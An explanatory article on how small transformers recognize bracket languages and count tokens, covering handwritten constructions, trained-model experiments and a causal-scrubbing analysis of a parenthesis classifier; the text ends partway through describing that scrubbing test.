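# How transformers match brackets, count tokens and recognize formal languages

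## Bracket languages, counting tasks and the parts of a transformer

The transformer is the neural network architecture behind today's large language models. It reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and computes a vector of numbers for each one. Commercial models have billions of adjustable weights, far too many to inspect one by one, so researchers who want to follow the computation in detail often train very small transformers on artificial tasks. Two common tasks are checking whether brackets nest properly and counting how often each token occurs. For both, theorists have chosen weights by hand that provably solve the task, which is called a construction. Other researchers have trained transformers on the same tasks and looked for the same mechanism inside them, sometimes finding it and sometimes finding something else.

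### Bracket languages

The bracket tasks come from formal language theory. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a formal language is any set of strings, finite or infinite. A recognizer is a device that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* that the classical theory is about recognizers, while many experiments on neural networks measure something other than recognition.

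Dyck-1 is the language of well-nested brackets of one type. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) define it in *The Transformer Cookbook* by two conditions: every prefix (initial stretch of the string) has at least as many opening as closing brackets, and the whole string has equal numbers of each. The string `()(())` meets both conditions. The string `())(()` has three brackets of each kind, but it is not in Dyck-1 because its third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened.

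Dyck-k allows k types of bracket and requires each closing bracket to match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. For example, Dyck-2 contains `([])` but excludes `([)]`. The bounded language Dyck-(k, D) contains the strings of Dyck-k that nest at most D deep. Dyck-(2, 2) contains `([])` but excludes `([()])`, which is in Dyck-2, because it reaches depth 3. Shuffle-Dyck-k only requires the brackets of each type, taken alone, to form a string in Dyck-1, so brackets of different types may cross. Shuffle-Dyck-2 therefore contains `([)]`, but it excludes `])[(`, where the closing brackets come before their opening brackets.

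Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that any context-free language (the class that covers most programming-language syntax) can be obtained from a Dyck language by intersecting the Dyck language with a simpler one and then rewriting the symbols. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives a linguistic reason for studying the bounded version. Subjects and verbs in English can nest like brackets, but clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

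### Stacks and depth profiles

The textbook method for recognizing Dyck-k uses a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. The recognizer puts each opening bracket on top of the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the top entry if the types match and rejects the string otherwise. It accepts if the stack is empty when the string ends. Here is the procedure on `([]())`, with the nesting depth (opening brackets minus closing brackets so far) at each step.

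| Position | Symbol | Stack afterwards | Nesting depth | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| 2 | `[` | `([` | 2 | `]` |
| 3 | `]` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| 4 | `(` | `((` | 2 | `)` |
| 5 | `)` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| 6 | `)` | empty | 0 | none |

The depth column, read from top to bottom as 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, is the string's depth profile. With one bracket type, every symbol on the stack is the same, so only the stack's height matters and a single counter can replace it. The counter goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing one, and the string is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. A transformer has no running counter, but it can compute a scaled version of this count by averaging.

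With two bracket types, depth alone is not enough. The depth is 2 after both position 2 and position 4 in the table, but the only closing bracket allowed next is `]` in the first case and `)` in the second. A separate counter for each type doesn't solve this. On `([)]`, the round-bracket counter runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square-bracket counter runs 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither goes negative and both end at zero, so the pair of counters accepts a string that Dyck-2 excludes. The two counters recognize Shuffle-Dyck-2 instead. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, classify Dyck-1 as a one-counter language and the Shuffle-Dyck languages as multi-counter languages.

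The pair of counters doesn't record the order in which the open brackets arrived. At depth 10 with two types, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible stacks, but the counters can distinguish only 11 cases. A model needs only the top of the stack to pick the next closing bracket. An attention head could in principle look this up directly, but every closing bracket exposes a new top.

A depth limit makes the number of possible stacks finite. Dyck-(2, 3) has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, so a machine with one state per stack and no other memory can recognize it. Every bounded Dyck language is therefore regular, the simplest major class in the theory, as Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) note in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*. With a single bracket type, the language can be written as a short pattern. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026)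 gives (ab)\* for depth 1 and (a(ab)\*b)\* for depth 2, where a opens, b closes and the star means any number of repetitions. The limit also requires a recognizer to detect when it has reached depth D, where another opening bracket is illegal. A recognizer for Dyck-1 never has to detect a particular depth above zero.

### Task formats

In whole-string classification, the network reads a string and outputs the probability that it belongs to the language. In next-symbol prediction, the network outputs, at every position, the set of symbols that could legally come next, including an end marker. After `([` in Dyck-2, the correct set is `(`, `[` and `]`. Bhattamishra and colleagues count a string as correct only if the predicted set is right at every position, so a constant guess scores close to zero, whereas it would score 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test. Language modelling is similar to next-symbol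 prediction, except that the network gives a probability for each possible next symbol.

Counting experiments mostly use the histogram task, where the network outputs, at each position, how many times that position's token occurs in the whole sequence. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) gives the example input A B D D B B, for which the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. The first B gets a 3 even though the other two Bs come later, so each position must have access to the entire sequence. The order of the tokens doesn't affect their counts, so shuffling the input only moves each count along with its token.

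Success in one format is only limited evidence of success in the others. A perfect next-symbol predictor can be used as a classifier by checking each symbol in turn and rejecting the string at the first one outside the predicted set, but a program outside the network does the checking. For the network itself to classify the string, it has to carry evidence of an early error to the final position, and Bhattamishra and colleagues add a layer to their construction to do this.

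Going from classification to prediction is harder, because a model can reach the right yes-or-no answer by a shortcut. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained classifiers on strings that either nested properly or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model can classify all of these strings correctly by comparing the two totals, without checking the order of the brackets. The choice of negative examples therefore matters. Butoi and colleagues generated half of their candidate negative examples at random and half by lightly editing legal strings. On Dyck-(2, 3), their transformer had the most trouble with strings only one or two edits away from a legal one.

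Next-symbol prediction also leaves some things untested. In Dyck-1 an opening bracket is always legal, a closing bracket is legal when the depth is above zero, and the end marker is legal when the depth is zero. A model can therefore answer perfectly without representing the difference between depth 3 and depth 4. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe a different weakness in language modelling. Any finite training set has a maximum depth, so the data fit Dyck-1 and a bounded Dyck language equally well. Next-symbol targets distinguish the two by listing the opening bracket as legal even at the deepest point. Butoi and colleagues added next-symbol and language-modelling targets to their classifiers' training, but neither helped consistently across languages.

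### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. In the small models of Bhattamishra and colleagues, these vectors have between 2 and 32 coordinates. The vectors then pass through one or more layers, each with an attention part followed by a feed-forward part.

Attention is where information moves between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position i by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

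$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position i fits the key at position j. The middle formula, called softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output $c_i$ is the weighted average of the values. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Equal scores give equal weights, a pattern known as uniform attention, and the head then outputs a plain average. Softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero, which is awkward in proofs, so theorists often substitute hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score. A layer can run several heads side by side.

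The causal mask sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity whenever j comes after i, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Next-symbol prediction needs the mask because the network could otherwise copy the answer from the input. The histogram models of Behrens and colleagues have no causal mask, but some add a start token before the sequence, which gives every head a fixed token that is never counted.

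Attention without a mask does not depend on the order of tokens, so it cannot distinguish `()` from `)(`. Positional encodings fix this by adding to each token's embedding a vector that depends on its position. Common choices are sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, or vectors learned in training. Yao and colleagues instead use a single number, i/n for position i in a string of length n. With this encoding, their transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on bounded Dyck strings much longer than those in training, whereas the two common choices generalized poorly. Butoi and colleagues used sine and cosine encodings, training on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500. Their best transformer correctly classified 82% of the Dyck-(2, 3) test strings. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the encoding may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

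The feed-forward layer transforms each position's vector separately, using the same weights everywhere:

$$F(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The feedforward layer can make comparisons because its hidden units take a maximum with zero. For example, max(0, −x) is positive exactly when x is negative, so one hidden unit can detect that the nesting depth has dropped below zero.

Attention and feed-forward layers both add their output to the vector they received instead of replacing it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Constructions use its coordinates to store separate values. For example, one layer writes the bracket depth into an empty coordinate, and a later layer reads it from there.

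Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Without the scale and shift, and without the small constant added to avoid dividing by zero, the vectors (3, 1) and (0.3, 0.1) both become (1, −1). Normalization can thus magnify a tiny difference into a usable one, but it loses the difference's original size. Some theoretical analyses depend on this effect and others omit layer normalization, which is one reason why results about "transformers" can seem to contradict each other.

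### Tools for examining a trained network

A probe is a simple model, often a linear map, that researchers train to read a quantity such as nesting depth from a network's internal activations. If the probe works on new strings, the activations contain that quantity, but the network may not use it.

Ablation means removing part of the computation, for instance by replacing a head's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs, and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. A drop in performance is evidence that the part matters, but Li and colleagues observe that several explanations of what the part does often fit the same drop.

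Activation patching runs the network on two inputs and copies a chosen activation from one run into the other. For example, the prefixes `([` and `((` have the same depth but need different closing brackets. If copying an activation from the `((` run into the `([` run switches the prediction from `]` to `)`, that activation carries information about which bracket is open.

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation of a model's behavior. If the explanation is correct, certain inputs should be interchangeable for a given component, so the researcher swaps in activations from randomly chosen interchangeable inputs and checks whether performance drops. For example, if a head's output depends only on nesting depth, replacing it with the output from any other string at the same depth should not reduce performance.

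### Why researchers use these tasks

All of these tools work better when researchers know exactly what to look for. A correct algorithm for matching brackets or counting fits in a few lines, whereas nobody has specified the algorithm a large language model should use to write an essay. The bracket or counting algorithm determines the value of every intermediate quantity at every position, so a researcher can compare an explanation of a trained model with the true depth or the true top of the stack. Test strings are also easy to generate, including those for which two candidate explanations predict different results.

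Knowing an algorithm that solves a task does not show which algorithm a network has learned. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studied two-layer transformers that handled bounded Dyck strings almost perfectly. Their attention patterns typically did not match the stack-like pattern that an earlier study reported.

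## How uniform attention measures nesting depth

A transformer can track nesting depth with uniform attention, which gives equal weight to every symbol read so far. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved this with a construction in which an attention head averages the values assigned to those symbols. If each opening bracket contributes +1 and each closing bracket −1, the average is the nesting depth divided by the number of symbols read so far.

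### From an average to a test of depth

For Dyck-1 the construction uses vectors with only two coordinates. An opening bracket has the embedding (+1, −1) and a closing bracket has (−1, +1). The key matrix is all zeros, so every attention score is 0, and softmax under the causal mask gives each of the first i positions a weight of 1/i. The value matrix leaves the embeddings unchanged. Writing $d_i$ for the nesting depth after position i, the head's output is

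$$c_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} v_j = \left(\frac{d_i}{i},\; -\frac{d_i}{i}\right)$$

Dividing by i changes the size of the depth but not its sign, and recognizing Dyck-1 requires only the sign. The feed-forward layer tests the sign with two hidden units, max(0, $d_i/i$) and max(0, −$d_i/i$). The first is positive when at least one bracket is still open, and the second is positive when closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. Here are the numbers for `(())()`.

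| Position | Symbol | Nesting depth | Depth ÷ position | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1 | `(` or `)` |
| 2 | `(` | 2 | 1 | `(` or `)` |
| 3 | `)` | 1 | 1/3 | `(` or `)` |
| 4 | `)` | 0 | 0 | `(` or end |
| 5 | `(` | 1 | 1/5 | `(` or `)` |
| 6 | `)` | 0 | 0 | `(` or end |

The two units determine the last column. The first is positive exactly when a closing bracket is legal, and both are zero exactly when the string may end, so one layer is enough for next-symbol prediction.

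Classifying the whole string takes a second layer. The string `())(()` has three brackets of each kind, so its average at position 6 is 0, just like that of `(())()`. But at position 3 its depth is −1 and its average is −1/3. Yang and colleagues show how to detect such errors with a second uniform head. The first layer's feed-forward part writes $E_i$ = max(0, −$d_i/i$) into an empty coordinate, and the second head averages these values over the string. For `())(()` the errors are 0, 0, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, so the final position receives 1/18. For any string in Dyck-1 it receives 0. The string is balanced if this error average and the final depth are both zero.

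The last comparison with zero is difficult because a feed-forward layer of this kind computes a continuous function, which cannot jump from "no" to "yes" at exactly zero and needs a margin. Yang and colleagues calculate that in a string of length n, the smallest nonzero depth ratio at the end is 1/n and the smallest nonzero error average is 1/n². For 1,000 symbols, these are 0.001 and 0.000001. A network with fixed weights can therefore give a clear yes or no only up to some maximum length, unless a program outside the network makes the final comparison. Numerical precision also sets a limit, but Bhattamishra and colleagues note that the length the construction can handle grows exponentially with the number of bits.

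### One pair of coordinates per counter

The same head can compute the separate counts that Shuffle-Dyck requires. With k bracket types, the vectors have 2k coordinates. Each bracket puts +1 and −1 (or −1 and +1) into the pair for its own type and zeros everywhere else. On `([)]`, the round-bracket ratio runs 1, 1/2, 0, 0 and the square-bracket ratio runs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 0. Both counts are divided by the position in the whole string, so a single average tracks the two types separately. Like a pair of counters, the construction recognizes Shuffle-Dyck-2 but not Dyck-2.

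The steps up and down need not be equal. Bhattamishra and colleagues apply the construction to Boolean expressions in prefix notation, where each operator comes before its arguments. The counter tracks how many arguments are still missing. It starts at 1, and each symbol adds its arity (the number of arguments it takes) minus one. In `∧ ~ 0 1`, the binary operator `∧` raises the count to 2, the unary operator `~` leaves it at 2, and the two constants lower it to 1 and then 0, which completes the expression. The string `~ 1 0` is invalid because the count reaches 0 before the last symbol, which lowers it to -1. A more general version of the proof covers any counter machine whose updates depend only on the current symbol.

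### What averaging loses

In the table above, the depth is 1 at position 1 and 2 at position 2, yet the ratio is 1 in both cases. Depth 1 also appears with ratios of 1, 1/3 and 1/5. The average preserves the proportion of opening brackets among the symbols so far, but not their number.

This loss also occurs with unequal weights. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that a transformer with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask cannot distinguish "10" from "1100", no matter how its attention scores depend on the symbols. Suppose a position gives every 1 a score of 2 and every 0 a score of 0. The single 1 in "10" receives a weight of 0.88. Each 1 in "1100" receives 0.44, so their total is also 0.88. Softmax divides by the sum over all visible tokens, and doubling every count doubles both the numerator and the denominator. Every 1 then has the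 same vector in both strings, as does every 0, and the argument repeats at the next layer.

With a causal mask, uniform attention can distinguish "10" from "1100", but only from the second layer on. At the last position of either string, a uniform head in the first layer computes the same fraction of 1s, 1/2. Earlier positions attend to shorter prefixes, which differ between the strings. From first position to last, the fractions are 1 and 1/2 in "10", and 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 in "1100". A uniform head in the second layer that averages these fractions outputs 0.75 for "10" and about 0.79 for "1100".

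*Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (Ouellette, Pfister and Jud, 2023) tested the effect on a counting task. Given a grid of coloured cells, the model had to output, for each cell, how many cells shared its colour. Softmax prevents the model from simply attending to all the cells of the same colour and adding them up, because d matching cells each get a weight of 1/d and the sum is 1 whatever d is. A standard one-layer encoder, trained on grids of up to 6×6, scored between 25% and 32% on grids from 6×6 to 20×20. A version without softmax or layer normalization scored 100% at every size.

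That version removed both layer normalization and softmax, so the comparison alone cannot separate their effects. Ouellette and colleagues therefore put layer normalization back around the attention part and left softmax out. Accuracy stayed at 99.97% on 6×6 grids but fell to 30% on 15×15 grids. Layer normalization thus mostly hurt performance on larger grids, and softmax is more likely the reason the standard model failed even on sizes it had trained on. The modified versions also had a simpler feed-forward layer, which may have contributed.

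### How a start token recovers totals

The total is recoverable if the average includes something whose count is already known. A start token, placed before the string, always occurs exactly once. Give it a value of 1 in a third coordinate, where every bracket has 0, and a value of 0 in the two depth coordinates. After i brackets the head averages over i + 1 tokens, and its output is

$$\left(\frac{d_i}{i+1},\; -\frac{d_i}{i+1},\; \frac{1}{i+1}\right)$$

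Averaging divides the depth, in the first coordinate, and a total of 1, in the third, by the same number, so dividing the first coordinate by the third recovers the depth. In `(())()`, the first and third coordinates are 1/2 and 1/2 after position 1, 2/3 and 1/3 after position 2, and 1/6 and 1/6 after position 5, which gives depths of 1, 2 and 1.

A feed-forward layer can often use these numbers without dividing. To detect that the depth has reached a limit D, one hidden unit can compute

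$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{d_i}{i+1} - \frac{D-1}{i+1}\right)$$

which is positive exactly when the depth is at least D. The factor D − 1 is a fixed weight on the third coordinate, so the same unit works at every position. This turns a question about a total back into a question about a sign.

Layer normalization can also remove the dependence on position, because it cancels any common scale factor in a vector. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* uses this in a proof about two-layer transformers with a causal mask, a start token and no positional encoding. The first layer's uniform head produces a vector proportional to (depth, 1), and normalization removes the factor that depends on position, so a later layer can read the depth itself. For example, if we ignore the small constant that prevents division by zero, normalization turns the vector (depth, 1, 0) / (i + 1) into about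 (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) when the depth is 1 and about (1.22, 0, −1.22) when the depth is 2, at any position i.

In the colour-counting experiment, layer normalization hurt because the raw output was a total and normalizing removed its size. When uniform attention measures nesting depth, the raw output is an average, and with a start token the size of the vector reflects only the position, so removing it helps.

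The recovered totals get harder to tell apart as they grow. In the same small example, depths 10 and 11 give normalized vectors that differ by at most about 0.01 in any coordinate. The values also get closer together before normalization. A run of n opening brackets after a start token gives a first coordinate of n/(n + 1), which is 0.909 for ten brackets and 0.917 for eleven, but 0.9901 for a hundred and 0.9902 for a hundred and one. Barbero and colleagues prove more generally that if the influence of positional encodings fades with distance, repeating the last token of a sequence changes the final vector less and less as the sequence grows, until the computer's number format can no longer represent the difference.

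A transformer can sometimes find the first position in a string without a start token. At that position, the average of all visible symbols equals the first symbol. If the second symbol is different, every later average mixes at least two symbols, so the transformer can detect the first position by comparing each symbol with the running average. Later layers can then use that position as a start token. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) uses this method in a nine-layer construction that recognizes Dyck-k, without a start token or positional encoding, with probability at least 1 − 1/k. The guarantee is one half for two bracket types and zero for Dyck-1, because a Dyck-1 string can begin with `((`.

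### What trained one-layer models compute

Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in the smallest trained models that generalized well. They found that a single layer with a single head could learn Shuffle-Dyck and Boolean expressions. In the Shuffle-2 model, different coordinates of the attention output followed the depth-to-length ratios of the two bracket types, with a Pearson correlation of about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The attention weights were nearly uniform, and the value vectors of an opening bracket and its closing bracket had opposite signs and similar sizes. A model trained on four bracket types likewise had coordinates that followed each of the four ratios.

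Uniform weights and opposite values already imply that the output is proportional to depth divided by length, so the correlation mainly confirms that those two observations hold closely enough. A correlation doesn't normally prove that a network uses a quantity, but in a model with one layer and one head, the feed-forward layer gets information about earlier symbols only through that head's output. A more serious limitation is that the analysis covers only models that generalized, so it cannot show how often training produces this solution.

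In the Boolean-expression model, the value for a ternary operator (one with three arguments) was almost three times the value for a unary operator, so the values were roughly proportional to arity. The construction instead uses arity minus one, which gives 2 for a ternary operator and 0 for a unary one. Attention weights always add up to 1, so adding 1 to every value adds exactly 1 to the output, which a bias in the next layer can subtract. The trained model can therefore have different weights from the handwritten one and still carry out the same computation.

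### Position schemes and longer strings

The construction uses no positional encoding, and models without one also generalized best in experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, who trained on 10,000 Shuffle-2 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on longer ones. Absolute encodings depend on a symbol's position in the string, and relative encodings depend on the distance between two symbols. Models without an encoding rely on the causal mask alone. The table gives the percentage of strings with a correct prediction at every position.

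| Position scheme | Up to 50 symbols | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute encodings | 100 | 85.2 | 63.3 |
| Relative encodings | 100 | 51.6 | 3.8 |
| Causal mask only | 100 | 100 | 93.0 |

All three schemes work at the training lengths of up to 50 symbols, so the difference appears only on longer strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the encodings fail there because longer strings contain positions that did not occur in training. The gap was smaller on plain Dyck-1, where absolute encodings and the mask alone both scored 100% at all three lengths. Each figure is the mean of the five best results from a large search over model settings, so the table shows what well-tuned training can achieve.

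Success was much rarer in a later, harder test. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained models to predict the legal next symbols in Dyck-1 strings with up to 32 bracket pairs and tested them on strings with up to 256. They ran each combination of three model sizes and nine position schemes five times, for a total of 135 runs. Only one run stayed above 90% accuracy at every length. It used a medium-sized model with a start token and no positional encoding, a setting where the averaging construction works in principle at any length. That result fits the theory, but one success in 135 runs also means that training usually found something else, and the test scores alone do not establish that the successful model used averaging.

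### Two languages that averaging cannot handle

Reset-Dyck-1 adds a symbol `#` that cancels everything before it, so only the brackets after the last `#` have to balance. A program with a counter can easily handle this by setting the counter back to zero at each `#`. A single attention layer with a causal mask and no positional encoding can't, because the order of the earlier symbols doesn't affect its output at the final position. For example, it gives the same final output for the prefixes `((#()` and `#((()`, which contain the same five symbols and end in the same one. The string may end after the first prefix, where only `()` counts, but not after the second, where two brackets are still open.

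Positional encodings don't solve the problem in a single layer, because the score between the final bracket and an earlier one still depends only on those two symbols and their positions, not on whether a `#` lies between them. The `#` cannot cancel the earlier brackets either, because its value vector is the same whatever came before it. With a second layer, the vector at `#` can already contain information about the preceding brackets. The experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues are consistent with this reasoning. At training lengths, one-layer models scored 45.1% with the mask alone and 55.8% with positional encodings, while two-layer models scored 100% with either. On longer strings, the two-layer models still scored above 99%. The evidence that two layers suffice comes from these trained models, since the argument explains only why one layer fails.

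The other failure is that, without a start token or positional encoding, the model cannot enforce a maximum depth of 2 or more, however many layers it has. In Dyck-1 with a depth limit of 2, a second opening bracket is legal after `(` but a third is illegal after `((`. Every position in a run of opening brackets averages identical vectors, so the result is that same vector, whatever the attention weights and the length of the run. The same happens in every later layer, so the model must give the same answer after one opening bracket as after two. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish an even run of one symbol from an odd run, so it cannot recognize parity either. A depth limit of 1 is an exception because an opening bracket is then illegal after any opening bracket, and the model only needs the current symbol.

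Bhattamishra and colleagues found the same division when they trained transformers. With the mask alone, accuracy was 100% for a depth limit of 1 but 7.8% for a limit of 2, even on strings no longer than the 100-symbol maximum used in training. Positional encodings raised accuracy for a limit of 2 to 74.6% at those lengths, but it was only 3.1% on strings of 102 to 200 symbols. Bounded Dyck languages are simpler than Dyck-1 in the formal theory but harder for this mechanism, because the sign of the depth can be computed easily, while identifying an exact depth other than zero requires extra information.

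A start token supplies that information. A run of n opening brackets now gives n/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 1), a different pair of values for each n, and the hidden unit described earlier can detect the limit. A solution therefore exists, but training may not find it. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer models with rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys according to position, on Dyck-1 with a depth limit of 4. The models solved the task at every length when the training and test strings were equally long. When the test strings were longer, none of the 27 combinations reached 256 bracket pairs, including those with a start token and no positional encoding.

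## How a trained classifier decides whether parentheses balance

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, described head by head how a small trained transformer decides whether a string belongs to Dyck-1. According to this description, the model measures nesting depth by averaging, much like the handwritten construction, but it works from right to left and learned during training which positions to average over. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues then tested the description piece by piece in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The broad outline held up fairly well, but the finer details held up less well.

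### The model and its training data

The model has three layers with two attention heads each. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer. There is no causal mask, so each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The input consists of a start token at position 0, up to 40 brackets, an end token, and padding that the heads cannot attend to. The final linear layer computes the answer from the vector at the start token only, so all information about the brackets has to reach that position through attention.

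The training set had 100,000 labelled strings. About 92% of them were random strings with an even number of brackets. Balanced strings are rare among these (about 0.6% of all 40-bracket strings balance), so the team added more until they made up about 26%. The remaining training strings were special cases, such as the empty string and strings of odd length, and adversarial strings that had caused trouble for other models.

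The model classifies 99.99% of the random strings correctly. It performs poorly on the adversarial strings, which Chan and colleagues left out of their experiments. Their explanation therefore covers how the model classifies random strings correctly, and its behaviour on adversarial strings might need a different explanation.

### Two tests, read from right to left

The two tests for Dyck-1, equal counts and a depth that never falls below zero, also work from right to left if each closing bracket raises the depth and each opening bracket lowers it. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model works in this direction because its answer comes from position 0. The suffix that starts at position 1 is always the whole string, so the overall count is at the same position for strings of any length. If the model counted from left to right, the overall count would be at the last bracket, whose position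 varies.

The model tracks proportions instead of depths. Let $p_i$ be the share of opening brackets from position $i$ to the last bracket. The equal-count test is $p_1 = 0.5$, and the depth test is $p_i \le 0.5$ at every position. Here are the values for one balanced and one unbalanced string.

| Position i | Suffix of `(())` | $p_i$ | Suffix of `())(` | $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(())` | 1/2 | `())(` | 1/2 |
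| 2 | `())` | 1/3 | `))(` | 1/3 |
| 3 | `))` | 0 | `)(` | 1/2 |
| 4 | `)` | 0 | `(` | 1 |

Both strings pass the equal-count test. The string `())(` fails the depth test at position 4, where the suffix is a single unclosed opening bracket. A left-to-right count shows the same error as a depth of −1 after position 3.

When the counts are unequal, the direction does affect the depth test. The string `(()(()` has four opening brackets and two closing ones. It passes from left to right because its depth never goes below zero, but it fails from right to left at position 4, where the suffix `(()` is two-thirds opening brackets. The right-to-left depth test rejects every string with too many opening brackets, because $p_1$ is above 0.5 for these strings. The equal-count test is only needed for strings with too many closing brackets, such as `()))`. The overlap between the two tests makes some of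 the experimental results hard to interpret.

### Head 0.0 averages over the suffix

In the first layer, an attention score can depend only on the two tokens and their positions. Chan and colleagues found that when head 0.0 attends from an opening bracket, its scores are almost the same for opening and closing brackets, so the weights depend almost entirely on the bracket's position and the length of the string. The head gives roughly equal weight to its own position and every later one, and little to earlier positions. The model has no causal mask, but it has learned to use its positional encodings as an approximate mask that hides earlier positions instead of later ones.

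The next question is what the head writes. Each symbol contributes a vector, which the head's value and output matrices determine. The contributions of opening brackets point in nearly the same direction at every position, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.994 to their mean (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one). For closing brackets the figure is 0.995. The two means, $h_{open}$ and $h_{close}$, point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.995. The weighted average is therefore approximately

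$$p_i\, h_{open} + (1 - p_i)\, h_{close} \;\approx\; (2p_i - 1)\,\frac{h_{open} - h_{close}}{2}$$

So the head writes one number, $2p_i - 1$, along a fixed direction. At positions 1 through 4, this number is 0, −1/3, −1, −1 for `(())` and 0, −1/3, 0, 1 for `())(`. It is the same ratio as in the handwritten construction, but computed over the suffix instead of the prefix.

This analysis applies only where the head attends from an opening bracket, but those positions are enough for both tests. A balanced string always starts with an opening bracket, so $p_1$ is available where it is needed. In a right-to-left scan, the depth can first fall below zero only at an opening bracket, as it does at position 4 of `())(`.

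### The feed-forward layers apply the thresholds

The feed-forward parts of the first two layers turn these proportions into approximate yes-or-no features. At position 1 they compute the equal-count test, and at every position they compute the depth test for the suffix starting there.

The construction's two hidden units could do this, with $2p_i - 1$ as their input. The depth test uses only the unit that detects too many opening brackets, while the equal-count test checks that both units are zero at position 1. The limit of 40 brackets keeps the input away from zero when a test fails. For an even-length string with unequal counts, $2p_1 - 1$ is at least 0.05 away from zero, and at the first position that fails the depth test, $2p_i - 1$ is at least 1/39, or about 0.026. Chan and colleagues did not identify which neurons perform this step, so these two units only illustrate that it is possible.

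The model's third check, made at position 1, is whether the string starts with an opening bracket. This check is logically redundant, because any string that starts with a closing bracket fails at least one of the other tests. For example, `)(()` has equal counts but fails the depth test at position 2. But the check is easy for a transformer, because the token at position 1 is already in the residual stream there.

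After these steps, position 1 of `(())` has passed the checks for equal counts and for an opening bracket, and all four positions have passed the depth check. The string `())(` gets the same results, except that position 4 fails the depth check.

### Three heads bring the results to the start token

Heads 1.0 and 2.0 both copy the result at position 1 to the start token. According to the description, this result combines the equal-count check with the opening-bracket check. Head 1.0 comes before the second layer's feed-forward part, so it can only copy what the first layer has computed. Head 2.0 can also use the second layer's results.

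Head 2.1 handles the depth test, whose results are harder to gather because a failure can occur at any position. The head attends mostly to positions that failed, which makes it write a vector that favours the answer "unbalanced". If a failed position gets an attention score of 6 and every other position gets 0, a single failure among 40 positions receives about 91% of the weight. It would receive 2.5% under uniform attention, which Yang and colleagues' construction uses for this step.

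For `(())`, all three heads push the output toward "balanced". For `())(`, heads 1.0 and 2.0 should also push it toward "balanced" because the string passes their test, while head 2.1 detects the failure at position 4 and pushes it toward "unbalanced". The model answers correctly if one strong failure signal is enough for the output layer to classify the string as unbalanced.

To test whether the heads divide the work this way, the team estimated how much heads 2.0 and 2.1 each push the output towards "balanced" or "unbalanced", by holding one head's output fixed and averaging over random choices for the rest of the residual stream. As expected, both heads pushed the output towards "balanced" on balanced strings. On strings that failed only the combined count test, head 2.0 pushed it towards "unbalanced" and head 2.1 did not, which was also expected.

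The description fitted the other groups less well. For strings like `())(` that fail only the depth test, head 2.0 pushed the output towards "unbalanced" about half the time, even though these strings pass the combined count test. For strings that fail both tests, head 2.1 sometimes pushed the output towards "balanced". Chan and colleagues had some early evidence for a mechanism that would explain the first mismatch. Head 1.1, which has no role in the description, seems to detect some depth failures and copy that information to position 1, where head 2.0 can read it.

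### Testing the explanation by swapping activations

Chan and colleagues tested the description with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from strings that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

If the reference string is `(())` and heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry only the result of the equal-count test, then head 1.0's output can be replaced with its output on `()()`, and head 2.0's with its output on `)(()`, since both strings have equal counts. Head 2.1's output can be replaced with its output on `()))`, which passes the right-to-left depth test, as `(())` does. Everything else that feeds directly into the model's output comes from a random string. If the explanation is correct, the model should still output "balanced" after these replacements.

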